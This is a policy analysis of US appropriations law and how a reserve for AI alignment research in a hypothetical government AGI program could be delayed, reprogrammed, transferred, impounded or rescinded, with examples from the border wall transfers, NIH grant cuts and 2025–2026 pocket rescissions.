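Congress often passes its spending laws late, which may delay a new reserve. The continuing resolution passed by both chambers funds agencies through December 11, 2026, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Section 104, as drafted by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in July, forbids agencies to use the money to "initiate or resume any project or activity" for which funds or authority were not available in fiscal 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Section by Section* describes the same restriction.

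If Congress were creating the $10 billion program in its 2027 bills, neither the program nor its alignment reserve could start until one of those bills became law. An existing program could continue, but only at the old rate. If its alignment floor was due to rise from $2 billion to $4 billion but the old floor carried over, the team would have about $395 million for the 72 days to December 11 instead of $789 million.

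A vague lump sum may be an advantage here. NIST could legally have used its research account for alignment research in 2026, whether or not it did, so it could argue that money for such work was available that year and that section 104 doesn't stop it from starting a project now. That seems a fair reading, though a cautious agency lawyer might still advise waiting.

A separate alignment account is more exposed to losing its funding because the drafters of the final spending act could leave it out. Section 106 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) ends the temporary money for an activity as soon as the regular spending act becomes law, even if that act makes no provision for the activity. Congress can make exceptions for named programs in a continuing resolution, but advocates of a new reserve would have to ask for one each time the budget was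 late.

### Amounts in a classified annex

Congress puts the amounts for many secret programs in classified annexes to its bills and reports, and it would probably do the same for a secret AGI project. GAO's general rule suggests that such an annex binds an agency only if the text of a law adopts it. If no law does, a line in the annex reserving $2 billion for alignment research has no more legal force than an ordinary committee report.

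A line in the annex would also have less political force. Only members of Congress and staff with access to the annex could notice if the project ignored it, and they couldn't complain in public. Outside researchers wouldn't know that the reserve existed.

Congress could reduce this problem by publishing the percentage and keeping the total secret. The public law could require that "not less than 20 percent of the amount specified in the classified annex" go to alignment research. This would tell the public that a binding floor existed without revealing the project's size to foreign governments. An auditor with access to the annex would still have to check whether the project had met the floor.

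## How can money be moved out of the reserve after the law is passed?

A reserve can shrink during the year without any change to the law. If the amount for alignment research appears only in a committee table, a program's managers can usually move the money after telling two committees and waiting a month. A minimum set in the law itself prevents most of these moves, but managers can still slowly reduce the reserve by charging overhead to it and leaving jobs unfilled.

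### From the director's request to the committees

Suppose the director of the imaginary AGI program wants to spend $50 million of alignment money on a training run. If the same appropriation account funds both alignment research and the training run, moving the money is a reprogramming. If the training run has its own account, moving the money is a transfer. *Transfer and Reprogramming of Appropriations* (Riccard and Fiorentino, 2023) explains that an agency may reprogram money unless a statute restricts it, but may transfer money only if a statute allows it.

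The director's budget office drafts a request showing which programs would lose and gain money. The head of the agency may have to approve it, and sometimes the department's secretary and OMB do too. The agency then writes to the House and Senate Appropriations Committees. The Pentagon also writes to the two Armed Services Committees. The Commerce Department must give notice 30 days before most large moves. Committee staff can ask questions during that time, and a chair can object in writing.

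A committee's objection doesn't legally stop the move, because of the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in INS v. Chadha. An immigration judge had let Jagdish Chadha stay in the United States, and the House of Representatives used a power in immigration law to overturn that decision. The Court ruled that Congress can change a person's legal position only by passing a bill through both chambers and sending it to the president. A committee therefore can't veto an official's decision either. Congress may still require notice and a waiting period, which give it time to pass a law blocking the move.

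Congress nevertheless kept writing committee approval into spending laws, and agencies mostly kept asking for it. NASA's experience helps explain why. In 1984 President Reagan announced that he would treat such provisions as requiring only notice. In response, the House Appropriations Committee moved to drop both the committees' veto over NASA's spending and NASA's permission to exceed its spending caps. NASA would then have needed a new law for every increase. Its administrator offered in writing not to exceed the caps without the committees' approval.

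The Pentagon's position is similar. Its own regulations require committee approval for certain moves of money, but it "does not view the requirement as legally binding", according to the Congressional Research Service (2019).

### The figure that a move is measured against

Committees need an agreed baseline to tell how much money an agency has moved. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* for fiscal 2027, that baseline is an operating plan that each agency must send the committees within 45 days of the spending law's enactment. The plan must include at least every "program, project, and activity," which the statement defines as any item with a dollar amount in a spending law or the reports that accompany it.

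A figure in a report is therefore useful even though it doesn't bind the agency. If the report lists $200 million for alignment research, the committees can see that a cut to $150 million is a 25% reduction. If the report only "encourages" alignment research, there may be no line for it in the plan, and the agency could stop the work without reporting a reprogramming.

The Pentagon's baseline is much more detailed for research than for operations. In operations accounts, the usual limit applies to moves between broad budget activities. One of these, the Army's operating forces, is listed at $38.6 billion in the Department of Defense's *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026). Congress controls some groups within it more closely, but an alignment team paid from an operations account could still lose its money through a move that exceeds no limit the committees monitor.

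The same document lists $10 million that Congress added for "AI integration", with a note that the Pentagon needs congressional approval before reducing it. The Pentagon applies this note to items that Congress has specifically increased and to money provided "only for" a purpose. An amount that the Pentagon requested and Congress approved unchanged doesn't get the note automatically. Advocates might therefore get better protection by persuading Congress to add $200 million for alignment research than by persuading the administration to request it.

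### The limits in each department

The 2026 spending law for Commerce, Justice and the science agencies requires notice to Congress before a reprogramming increases a program by more than $500,000 or 5%, whichever is less, or cuts one by 5%. Creating or eliminating a program also requires notice. The table compares these limits with those of other departments. The last column shows how much a department could move from a $200 million alignment line to a single large training program without taking the step in the third column.

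| Department and year | Limit | What the agency must do above it | Most it could move below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce, Justice and science agencies, 2026 | $500,000 or 5% for increases, 5% for cuts | Notify the committees 30 days ahead | $500,000 |
| Homeland Security, 2023 | $5 million or 10% for increases, 10% for cuts | Notify the committees 15 days ahead | $5 million |
| Energy, 2026 | $5 million or 10% | Notify the committees 30 days ahead and get their approval | $5 million |
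| Defense research, 2026 | $15 million or 20% of the line | Get the committees' approval | $15 million |

Where the table gives both an amount and a percentage, the lower one applies. The Pentagon's limit was $10 million in fiscal 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021). It is cumulative, so the Pentagon can't avoid it by moving $10 million twice. The Commerce rule doesn't specify whether small moves count together toward its limit.

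The Energy Department has supercomputers and could plausibly host an AGI project. Its 2026 law makes the amounts in the committee table binding and requires committee approval for large changes. If a court struck down the approval requirement under Chadha, the department might need only to give notice of such changes, or it might lose all permission to depart from the table.

The Energy Secretary can also waive these restrictions if complying would pose "a substantial risk to human health, the environment, welfare, or national security". The Secretary has until three days after the activity to tell the committees. A Secretary who believed that China was about to build AGI first could use the waiver to move alignment money into a training run. But the waiver covers only the restrictions in that section of the law, so a floor for alignment research written elsewhere should still apply.

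### Taking $200 million out of a $5 billion account

Suppose Congress gives the Commerce Department a $5 billion account for AI, and the explanatory statement assigns $200 million of it to alignment research. The department could take slightly less than $10 million from that line without reaching the 5% limit for cuts. But it would also have to avoid increasing any other program by more than $500,000, so it would need to divide the money among at least 20 programs. That would be of little use to a director who wants to fund one expensive training run.

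With 30 days' notice, however, the department could legally take the whole $200 million, even if both committees objected.

The department could also transfer the money to another account. In 2026 it may transfer up to 5% of an appropriation, as long as the transfers don't increase the receiving account by more than 10%. The 5% limit applies to the whole $5 billion appropriation rather than to each program within it, so the department could transfer up to $250 million, more than the entire $200 million alignment line. An account of at least $2 billion could receive all of the alignment money.

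| Route | Amount only in the explanatory statement | "Not less than $200 million" in the law |
|---|---|---|
| Reprogramming without notice | $500,000 to one program, or just under $10 million if at least 20 programs share it | Nothing |
| Reprogramming with 30 days' notice | $200 million | Nothing |
| Transfer with 30 days' notice | $200 million | Nothing, unless the transfer clause overrides the floor |

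A floor prevents an agency from reprogramming the reserved money because the notice rule only restricts moves that are otherwise legal and doesn't permit it to break another part of the law. An ordinary transfer doesn't reduce a fixed-dollar floor either. If Commerce transferred $250 million out of the account, it would still have to spend $200 million of the remaining $4.75 billion on alignment research. A percentage floor is less certain. If the law reserved 4% of the account, lawyers could argue over whether that meant 4% of the original amount ($200 million) or 4% of what remained after the transfer ($190 million).

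A careful drafter would also copy the ban on transfers that protects members' own projects at NIST. Without it, an agency lawyer might argue that Congress forbade transfers for those projects and chose not to for alignment research.

The Pentagon has much more room to transfer money. Each year Congress gives it general transfer authority up to a department-wide cap, which was $4 billion in fiscal 2020 and $6 billion in fiscal 2024. The Pentagon must promptly notify Congress of each transfer and may not use this authority for anything Congress has refused to fund, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Transfers under special authorities that Congress grants separately don't count toward the cap. A $200 million alignment line would fit under the cap many times over, and the ban on funding refused items restricts where the money goes without protecting the program that loses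 it.

### The border wall

The best-known test of these limits began in 2019. President Trump had asked Congress for $5.7 billion to build barriers on the Mexican border and received $1.375 billion. On February 15 he declared a national emergency and announced that he would take more money from other sources, mostly the defense budget.

The Pentagon used its general and special transfer authorities to move $2.5 billion into its counter-drug account, in two steps that spring. The first $1 billion came largely from Army personnel funds. A separate law, 10 U.S.C. § 284, lets the Pentagon use counter-drug money to build fences for other agencies. The Pentagon also used an emergency power over military construction, 10 U.S.C. § 2808, to take $3.6 billion from 127 construction projects.

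The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, Adam Smith, wrote that his committee denied the first transfer, and the chairman of the House defense appropriations subcommittee also objected, but the Pentagon went ahead. Congress then voted twice to end the emergency, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. Before Chadha, the two chambers could have ended the emergency without his signature.

The Pentagon took another $3.8 billion by transfer in fiscal 2020, bringing the total of the three amounts to $9.9 billion. The $3.8 billion used 63% of its combined limit for general and special transfers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Transfer and Reprogramming Authorities*. The Pentagon called the counter-drug transfers "reprogramming actions" instead of filing them as requests for prior approval. It had not used that label for completed moves since at least 1999.

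Environmental groups and several states sued. A federal judge in California blocked the first transfers, but in July 2019 the Supreme Court voted five to four to let the spending continue while the case went on. The majority thought the groups probably had no right to sue over the limits on transfers. In September 2019 GAO concluded that the first transfers were legal, but in June 2020 an appeals court ruled that the transfers were illegal.

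The Supreme Court agreed to decide the question, but President Biden stopped construction when he took office in January 2021. In July the Court set aside the appeals court's judgment without ruling on whether the transfers were legal, and the parties settled in 2023. Even a final ruling against the transfers would have come too late to prevent much of the construction.

The committees' usual threat to cut transfer limits also had little effect. The House voted to cut the Pentagon's limits sharply for 2020, but the final law left them at about $6 billion in total.

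Most moves of money are much less dramatic than the one for the border wall, and agencies still generally seek the committees' agreement. But the wall was a top priority for the president, and an AGI race could be one too. An alignment team that lost its money in 2027 might have no right to sue, and even if it had that right, the AI project could be finished before the courts decided.

### Overhead, reorganizations and empty desks

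Managers can also reduce what a reserve buys without moving any money out of it, either by relabelling other work as alignment research or by charging the alignment team more for overhead. An agency can usually choose how to divide a program's money among salaries, rent and contracts without telling Congress, as Riccard and Fiorentino explain. If the AGI program charged every team 15% for guards, buildings and administration, the alignment team would pay $30 million of its $200 million. Some of this would be fair, since the team needs a building. But if the program raised the charge to 30%, the team would pay $60 million, and the accounts would still show $200 million spent on alignment research.

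Congress can limit such charges. Its 2026 law lets NIST transfer no more than $9 million, about 0.7% of its main research account, to the agency's working capital fund, which pays for shared services. A drafter could set a similar cap for an alignment reserve, but the cap would also have to cover charges that the program makes inside the account.

Universities charge overhead on research grants too. A $30 million grant pays for $20 million of research if the overhead rate is 50% of direct research costs, and about $26 million if it is 15%. The 2026 law requires Commerce, NASA and NSF to keep applying the rates universities had negotiated, after the administration tried to change how other agencies calculate them. A lower rate would make a reserve look more productive, but some universities might not be able to afford to house the research.

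A reorganization can leave the alignment budget intact while the team loses influence or staff. Commerce must give 30 days' notice before a reprogramming that reorganizes or renames an office, which would include renaming CAISI if the department used 2026 money to do it. Lending people to another team is harder to detect. The 2026 law sets a limit of 180 days a year on lending staff to the Commerce secretary's office unless that office pays for them, but the limit doesn't cover loans between two teams in the same bureau. For example, an alignment researcher could spend eight months fixing the main training run while still on the alignment payroll.

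Moving the team to another agency is more difficult. Under a general law, money can be transferred with a function only if the function itself has legally moved, and the new agency must use the money for its original purpose.

Cutting staff may be the most effective way to move the money quietly, because an alignment team needs people to spend it. Suppose the $200 million pays for 100 researchers and their experiments, and half the researchers leave. By June the team might have spent money at only half the planned rate, and the director could truthfully report that the team can't use all of it. June is also when agencies look for money to move. The Pentagon has to submit its requests for multiple reprogrammings by June 30, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*.

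Commerce must give notice if a reprogramming cuts a program's staff by 5%, which would be five people in this example, or if it uses savings from staff cuts to change other programs. A director who doesn't replace people who resign may not trigger either rule. The 2026 law also lets agencies, with notice, take money from other accounts to pay for layoffs that result from budget cuts, so money from an alignment account could pay for layoffs in another office.

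Congress itself can also cut a program's budget because earlier money went unspent. In the Army's operating-forces budget for 2026, it cut $221.7 million because of "historical unobligated balances" and $83.1 million because it expected the Army to spend less than planned on civilian pay. An alignment team that couldn't hire could lose money the same way, even if its supporters on the committee still backed it.

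Requiring a minimum number of staff would help protect the reserve. The 2026 law requires the National Weather Service to maintain the staffing it needs to protect life and property "to the maximum extent possible". That wording makes a shortfall easy to excuse, and "not fewer than 100 full-time researchers" would be easier to check.

### Tighter rules for 2026

Congress tried to limit these practices in its 2026 bills. According to Federal Budget IQ, the explanatory statement for Commerce and the science agencies forbids cuts to any listed program without the committees' approval, requires 45 days' notice of layoffs and sets a July deadline for reprogramming requests. The law itself requires spending plans, signed by the head of each agency, within 45 days. In FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*, a science-policy advocate praised the bills'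 "meaningful guardrails".

The ban on cuts without approval is the guardrail that would help an alignment team most, but it is also the weakest legally. It is in the statement, not the law, and even in the law a committee veto would be unenforceable under Chadha. The notice requirements are binding. For example, the Energy Department must give three business days' notice before sending a letter that ends a grant of more than $1 million, which would give an alignment team's supporters a little time to protest.

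Evidence on compliance is mixed. The Pentagon sent its 2026 baseline to the committees on March 4, 29 days after its spending law took effect. But the Senate Appropriations Committee complained in its statement that the Pentagon had not provided complete budget details for the $23 billion in funding for Golden Dome, a planned missile defense system, and that this kept the committees from overseeing the program properly.

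That $23 billion came from a reconciliation law, not from the annual spending bills with their detailed tables. The administration hopes to fund its AI infrastructure the same way. The committees would have no baseline for detecting a cut unless the new law named an amount for alignment research or required a spending plan that did.

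## Can a president refuse to spend the reserve?

A director can move alignment money into a training run, but a president can also try to keep the agency from spending it at all, which budget lawyers call impoundment. Federal law forbids most impoundments, but the Trump administration has withheld billions of dollars since January 2025. Several billion of that expired before any court had made a final decision on whether withholding it was legal.

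Nothing public suggests that the administration has refused to spend AI safety money. OMB was slow to release NIST's 2026 research funds but did release them, and the administration has asked for a larger budget for CAISI. A strong floor could make impoundment more tempting, though. If a president thinks the alignment team is slowing the project down but can't legally spend its money on training chips, he or she can still try to withhold it.

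### What the 1974 Act allows

Congress passed the *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* because President Richard Nixon had refused to spend large sums on programs he opposed. According to GAO's *Impoundment Control Act*, the Act's premise is that the president must commit the money Congress provides unless a law permits otherwise. To use either of the two exceptions, the president must send Congress a "special message".

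A deferral is a temporary hold on spending that can't last beyond the end of the fiscal year. The president may defer money only to provide for contingencies, to make savings that greater efficiency or changed requirements allow, or where another law specifically permits it. The original Act also allowed deferrals for policy reasons, but let either chamber of Congress overturn them. After the Supreme Court struck down one-chamber vetoes in Chadha, an appeals court held in 1987 that the power to defer money for policy reasons was invalid without the veto. Congress wrote the limit to the three current grounds into law that year.

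To cancel money permanently, the president must propose a rescission, and disliking the program is reason enough. The agency may then withhold the money for 45 calendar days of continuous session, excluding long recesses. If Congress hasn't passed a rescission bill by then, the agency must make the money available again. On June 3, 2025, the administration sent Congress such a request, and Congress cancelled roughly $9 billion, according to the Cato Institute's *Republicans Should Cut Waste While Avoiding Pocket Rescissions* (2026).

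The comptroller general, who heads GAO, reviews each special message and must tell Congress about any impoundment the president failed to report. The comptroller general may also sue in the federal district court in Washington to make an agency release money. Budget Counsel's *Section 1016* gives the text of the law, which requires the comptroller general to send Congress an explanatory statement and wait 25 calendar days of continuous session before suing.

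### Delay for good reasons and bad ones

An agency can be slow without breaking the Act. GAO calls a delay "programmatic" if it happens while the agency is taking the steps a program needs. *Key ICA Concepts* (2025), by the government-ethics group CREW, gives the example of a grant program at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). HUD had to write regulations before it could make any grants, so the president didn't have to report the delay.

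An alignment program would have many delays like this. It might need to write a call for proposals, clear researchers for classified work, or wait for the model those researchers will study. None of these delays would be an impoundment if people were really doing the work. A delay would be unlawful if the agency held the money because officials disagreed with Congress about the program. In *Department of Energy—Application of the Impoundment Control Act* (2025), GAO found a violation because the department had withheld 2025 money for a school energy program "for policy reasons".

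Officials rarely put an improper reason for withholding money in writing if they can avoid it. In 2021 GAO accepted President Biden's pause in building the border wall as a programmatic delay because his agencies were still doing reviews and planning, even though he had campaigned against the wall. A president hostile to alignment research could likewise order a long "review of research priorities" and keep staff working on it until the fiscal year ends in September.

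In ten recent decisions that it lists, GAO found violations in four, no violations in four, and a mix in two. One of the four in which it found no violations concerned layoffs in three oversight offices at the Department of Homeland Security, so laying off an alignment team's staff might not count as an impoundment either.

### Train v. City of New York and the constitutional dispute

In 1972 Congress overrode Nixon's veto of a clean-water law that authorized up to $5 billion for sewage works in fiscal 1973 and up to $6 billion in fiscal 1974. Nixon told the Environmental Protection Agency to allot the states no more than $2 billion and $3 billion for those years, and New York City sued. The government read the law's phrase "not to exceed" as permission to allot less, but the law also provided that the authorized sums "shall be allotted". In Train v. City of New York (1975), the Supreme Court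 held that the agency had to allot the full amounts.

Train v. City of New York supports an alignment reserve if its statute uses mandatory wording, but the Court interpreted only one statute. The government did not rest its case on a constitutional power to withhold money, so the Court did not decide whether presidents have one. The ruling also came more than two years after Nixon's order. The cities could still use the money, but money available for only one year would have expired long before the ruling.

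Russell Vought, the director of OMB, told senators in January 2025 that he agreed with Trump that the 1974 Act is unconstitutional. People who hold this view argue that an appropriation only caps what an agency may spend, and that the president's executive power includes deciding whether to spend all of it. They often cite Thomas Jefferson, who told Congress in 1803 that he hadn't spent $50,000 it had provided for gunboats because peace on the Mississippi had made them unnecessary.

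The opposing argument is that the Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", and an appropriation is a law. Jefferson's gunboats are a poor precedent because the law allowed him to build "not exceeding" 15, so he could legally build none. Conservative lawyers have also rejected a broad power to refuse to spend. In 1969 William Rehnquist, a Justice Department official who later became chief justice, advised that such a power was "supported by neither reason nor precedent". Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, wrote as an appeals judge in 2013 that even the president can't unilaterally withhold appropriated money for policy reasons.

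In her dissent from the Supreme Court's 2025 order on foreign aid in *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition*, Justice Elena Kagan notes that people filed more than 60 suits over President Nixon's impoundments, his refusals to spend money Congress had appropriated, and that courts consistently rejected his claim of a constitutional power to impound. The case against such a power seems clearly stronger for domestic research than for defense and foreign affairs, where presidents have constitutional powers of their own. A government could describe a state-run AGI project as defense.

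The administration also has a narrower argument that accepts the Act. In a "pocket rescission", a president proposes a rescission fewer than 45 days before the money expires, and the agency can hold the money until then. No Labels' *What Are “Pocket Rescissions,” and Are They Legal* quotes OMB's argument that the Act sets no deadline for rescission proposals, although the next section explicitly forbids deferrals past a certain point in the year. OMB argues that Congress would have written a similar limit on rescissions if it had wanted one.

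GAO relies on a different sentence, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act*, under which money proposed for rescission "shall be made available for obligation unless" Congress passes a rescission bill within the 45 days. GAO takes this to mean that the agency must get the money back in time to commit it sensibly. On OMB's reading, a president would need Congress's approval to cancel money in June but could cancel the same money without approval in September. It would be strange for Congress to have intended this in a law written to control impoundment, although OMB has a point about the contrast between the two sections.

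GAO reached the same conclusion about pocket rescissions in December 2018, during Trump's first term, at the joint request of the House Budget Committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat. Vought has accused GAO of being "hyper partisan" and of changing its position with the party in the White House, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, but the record doesn't support him, at least on pocket rescissions.

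### What the administration has withheld since January 2025

Trump froze more than $30 billion in foreign aid on his first day back in office. Agencies soon began withholding money for domestic programs too, including museums, libraries and Head Start, which serves poor families with young children. By December 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had identified 12 violations, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say Whether His Administration* (2026).

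The case closest to an alignment reserve is NIH. In GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services—National Institutes of Health* (2025), dated August 5, GAO found that the department had told its agencies to stop publishing notices of the meetings where experts review grant proposals. Publishing the notices is a key step in NIH's review process, so a memo about meeting notices could hold up research grants across the country. NIH also began cancelling grants it had already made. From February to June it awarded about $8 billion less than a year earlier and cut more than 1,800 active grants, Healthcare Dive reported. (The $8 billion measures how far behind NIH was in June, not how much researchers had permanently lost.)

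A federal judge in Massachusetts had meanwhile ordered NIH to restore many of the cancelled grants, worth about $783 million by the government's count. On August 21, 2025, the Supreme Court let NIH keep them cancelled while the case continued. It held, five to four, that claims for money under grant agreements probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. A different five-justice majority, which shared only Justice Amy Coney Barrett with the first, left in place the judge's ruling against the NIH guidance behind the cancellations.

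A week later, Trump tried the first pocket rescission in nearly 50 years. His August 28 message proposed cancelling about $4.9 billion in foreign aid, including $3.2 billion for development programs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump attempts pocket rescission to cut $4.9 billion in foreign aid* (2025). OMB put the hold into effect the next day with a letter changing the apportionments, as GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2025) records. The money was to expire at the end of September, but GAO calculated that the 45-day period for Congress to consider the request ran from September 9 to October 23, more than three weeks past the expiration.

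Aid organizations were already suing over the freeze. On September 3, District Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to commit $10.5 billion before the money expired. According to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court allows Trump to withhold $4B in foreign aid*, the government said it would spend $6.5 billion of this. That left $4 billion from the president's message in dispute.

On September 26 the Supreme Court suspended Ali's order for that $4 billion, with three justices dissenting. In a short, unsigned order, the majority found that the government had made a sufficient showing that the 1974 Act bars private groups from using the Administrative Procedure Act to enforce these appropriations. The government had made a similar showing that the groups couldn't get mandamus, an order compelling an official to perform a legal duty. The majority also found that the harm to the president's conduct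 of foreign affairs appeared to outweigh the harm to the groups. It called this a "preliminary view" and did not rule that pocket rescissions are legal or that the president has a constitutional power to withhold money.

Kagan thought the first reason was plainly wrong. The Act provides that nothing in it affects "the claims or defenses of any party to litigation concerning any impoundment". The government answered that this protected only lawsuits already under way in 1974, but the statute doesn't say that. A month earlier, the government itself had told an appeals court that private groups could bring such suits.

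*The Supreme Court's Decision in AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025), by Public Citizen, whose lawyers represented some of the plaintiffs, describes the decision as allowing pocket rescissions. That overstates what the Court decided, but it is a fair description of the practical effect, because the money was due to expire four days later.

The administration did it again in 2026, with domestic programs. On September 25, Trump proposed cancelling $810 million in 11 accounts, about $567 million of it for refugee assistance. Four days later, GAO concluded in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) that the president couldn't withhold the money past the end of the fiscal year. The House was away until after the November election (Freking, Associated Press, *Watchdog says Trump can’t cancel $800M in spending approved by Congress*), so Congress had practically no chance to vote on the request.

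Several groups sued in the last days of September. Seven states filed in northern California, and an association of education grant recipients filed in Washington over $24.9 million, according to Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026). Ten housing nonprofits had the most immediate success when Judge Jia Cobb suspended the expiry of nearly $56 million in housing counseling grants late on September 30, as reported by Hood-Nuño (2026) in *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds*. She had not decided whether the government must spend the money and only wanted to keep it from expiring before she could. The government objected that a court can't override deadlines set by Congress, according to Miller in *Judge temporarily blocks Trump’s efforts to cut $56M in housing funding*.

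Two months later the money was still safe, but the nonprofits hadn't received it. Public Radio East's *NC housing counseling programs face funding cuts in federal grant dispute* (2026) reports that Cobb heard arguments in late November but had not ruled by the end of the month, and that some counseling agencies in North Carolina had already cut staff and opening hours because of the delays. An alignment team that waited two months for its funding might lose researchers it couldn't easily replace.

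### Following $200 million from October to September

Suppose a spending law takes effect on time, on October 1, and provides "not less than $200,000,000" for alignment research, available until the following September 30. The agency plans to award most of the money to universities, but the president opposes the research. The table shows one way the year could go.

| When | What happens | Commitments in force | Is it lawful? |
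|---|---|---|---|
| October | OMB releases $5 million every two weeks | None | Probably, unless OMB means to stop the program |
| December | The agency withdraws its call for proposals to rewrite it | $10 million | Yes, if people are really rewriting it |
| February | The agency stops holding review meetings, on orders from above | $30 million | No, if GAO follows its NIH decision |
| April | The president defers $40 million because he thinks the research slows the project | $60 million | No |
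| June | The agency terminates $20 million in grants, of which universities have spent $5 million | $45 million | Depends on the grant terms and the reason |
| August 28 | The president proposes rescinding the other $155 million | $45 million | The proposal is lawful, but GAO and OMB disagree about holding the money past September 30 |
| September 30 | The $155 million expires | $45 million | No final court ruling |

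Alignment research would get 22.5% of its guaranteed minimum, and the words "not less than" would still be in the law.

OMB has to apportion money, partly so that agencies don't run out before the year ends, and small installments are normal early in the year. But $5 million every two weeks is only $130 million a year, so the program couldn't reach its floor at that rate. OMB can also attach conditions to the money it releases. In the summer of 2019 it used footnotes in apportionments to hold about $214 million in military aid for Ukraine, and GAO found in January 2020 that this had broken the Act. The footnotes made the hold look like a routine pause for a review, and outsiders learned about it mostly from leaks.

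The president could also try to make the April deferral look legal by claiming it would save money. But in Talking Points Memo's *Russ Vought Insists He Has a Neat Trick to Override Congress*, Bobby Kogan, a budget expert who worked in Biden's OMB, points out that "I hate this program" isn't one of the lawful reasons for a deferral.

The June terminations affect money that the agency has already committed. Federal grant rules let an agency end some grants that no longer serve its "program goals or agency priorities", and a new administration can change those priorities quickly. Since the fiscal year isn't over, the agency could use the $15 million that universities haven't spent for new awards. In this example, the money becomes part of the rescission instead.

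The last step works only if the president sends the message late enough in the fiscal year. If the 45-day period starts on August 17 or later, it covers the rest of the fiscal year even without a recess. If it starts on July 1, it ends on August 14, and the agency has 47 days to award the money.

A late spending law makes it easier for a president to avoid spending the reserve. On NIST's 2026 schedule, OMB would have released the full year's money on April 10, about 18 weeks before August 17. Many research competitions take longer than that from the call for proposals to the signed award, so an agency could lose much of the reserve in a pocket rescission even if it never deliberately delayed anything.

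### Who could sue, and what they could win

Someone who has lost an appropriation must find a court that will hear the case and then win before September 30. Appropriations law is often exempt from judicial review altogether, according to *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026), an article in the Washington University Law Review.

| Who sues | Where | What they could win | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
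| A university whose grant the agency terminated | Court of Federal Claims | Compensation | It can take years and usually won't restart the research |
| The same university, challenging the policy behind the termination | Federal district court | An order setting the policy aside | The order may not restore the grant |
| Universities that expected to receive the withheld money | Federal district court | An order to preserve or commit the money | The Supreme Court's preliminary view in 2025 |
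| The comptroller general | Federal district court in Washington | An order releasing the money | The 25-day wait, and GAO's reluctance to sue |
| The House or the Senate | Federal district court | An order against the withholding | Courts haven't settled whether a chamber can sue |
| The project's own alignment team | Probably nowhere | Probably nothing | Employees have no right to their program's budget |

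After the August 2025 order, a university that lost a grant may need two lawsuits. The Treasury normally pays Court of Federal Claims judgments from a permanent fund, so a university that wins there can still collect if the alignment money has expired. But if a researcher couldn't run an alignment experiment in 2027, compensation in 2030 doesn't make the 2027 model any safer.

The September 2025 order is the main obstacle when an agency never awarded the money. The order isn't final, and alignment grants to American universities have less to do with foreign affairs than aid to other countries does. A president could still argue to the Court that being ordered to fund alignment research would interfere with a race against China, and some justices might be persuaded.

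The housing groups have tried another route. The National Urban League's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) accuses the administration of cancelling the money to punish grantees for their past speech. The White House had publicly attacked one of the plaintiffs as a "radical left NGO". A First Amendment claim may survive even if the 1974 Act bars ordinary suits over appropriations. Alignment researchers could bring a similar claim only if a president had retaliated against them for something they had said, such as calling the project reckless. Suing would be harder if the president cited only the deficit as the reason for cutting their funding.

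The comptroller general has the clearest right to sue, but the 25-day wait makes this nearly useless against a late pocket rescission. To sue by September 30, the comptroller general would have to send the explanatory statement by September 4, and a recess would lengthen the wait. GAO had not sued over any of the violations it found under Trump, according to Talking Points Memo's *Dems Warn Trump Is Trying To ‘Ram Through’ His Ally* (2026). A comptroller general sued once, over housing money in 1975, and the government released the money before the court ruled.

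GAO may also become less willing to challenge the president. Its last permanent head, Gene Dodaro, retired at the end of 2025. Trump's nominee, Eric Ueland, is a deputy director of OMB, the office whose holds on spending GAO investigates. He told senators at his confirmation hearing that he had not read GAO's impoundment reports because he did not want to prejudge them. A Senate committee approved him 8 to 7 on December 1, 2026. If the full Senate confirms him, his term will last 15 years, longer than most people expect an AGI project to take.

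Individual members of Congress usually can't sue over lost appropriations, because the Supreme Court held in 1997 that a few legislators who had lost a vote weren't personally injured by the law they opposed. A whole chamber has a better argument that it can sue. In 2020 an appeals court let the House sue over the border wall transfers, but the Supreme Court set that judgment aside in 2021. The incoming Democratic majorities could vote to bring a new suit.

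Any of these plaintiffs has to sue before the money expires, because courts have generally held that they can keep it available past its deadline only if somebody sues in time. Cobb used this power in 2026. *Supreme Court Lets Trump Keep Freeze on Expiring Foreign Aid* (Tillman, 2025) reports that Ali had signaled in 2025 that he might extend the deadline if the government ran out of time to comply with his order. The Supreme Court then suspended the order. Universities that rely on alignment money should probably have a complaint drafted by August.

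### What protects the money

Longer availability helps most against a pocket rescission. Money with no end date can't expire, so the president must release it after 45 days unless Congress agrees to cancel it. Two-year money is vulnerable only near the end of the second year, and by then the agency should have committed most of it. But longer availability doesn't stop a president from delaying, and a judge would have less reason to hurry if the money had no expiry date.

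Mandatory wording helps too, particularly if it requires the agency to commit the money by a date. The 1974 Act doesn't override other laws that require an agency to obligate funds. In *Institute of Museum and Library Services—Applicability of the Impoundment Control Act* (2025), GAO found that the museum agency had withheld money protected by this exception, which the president therefore couldn't withhold even temporarily under the Act. GAO found no such conflict when it reviewed the 15 foreign-aid rescissions, so an ordinary appropriation evidently isn't enough. It is unclear whether "not less than $200,000,000 shall be for alignment research" would be enough. "The Secretary shall obligate not less than $200,000,000 for alignment research by June 30" is much more likely to qualify, and a court could cite the missed deadline if the agency still hadn't obligated the money in July.

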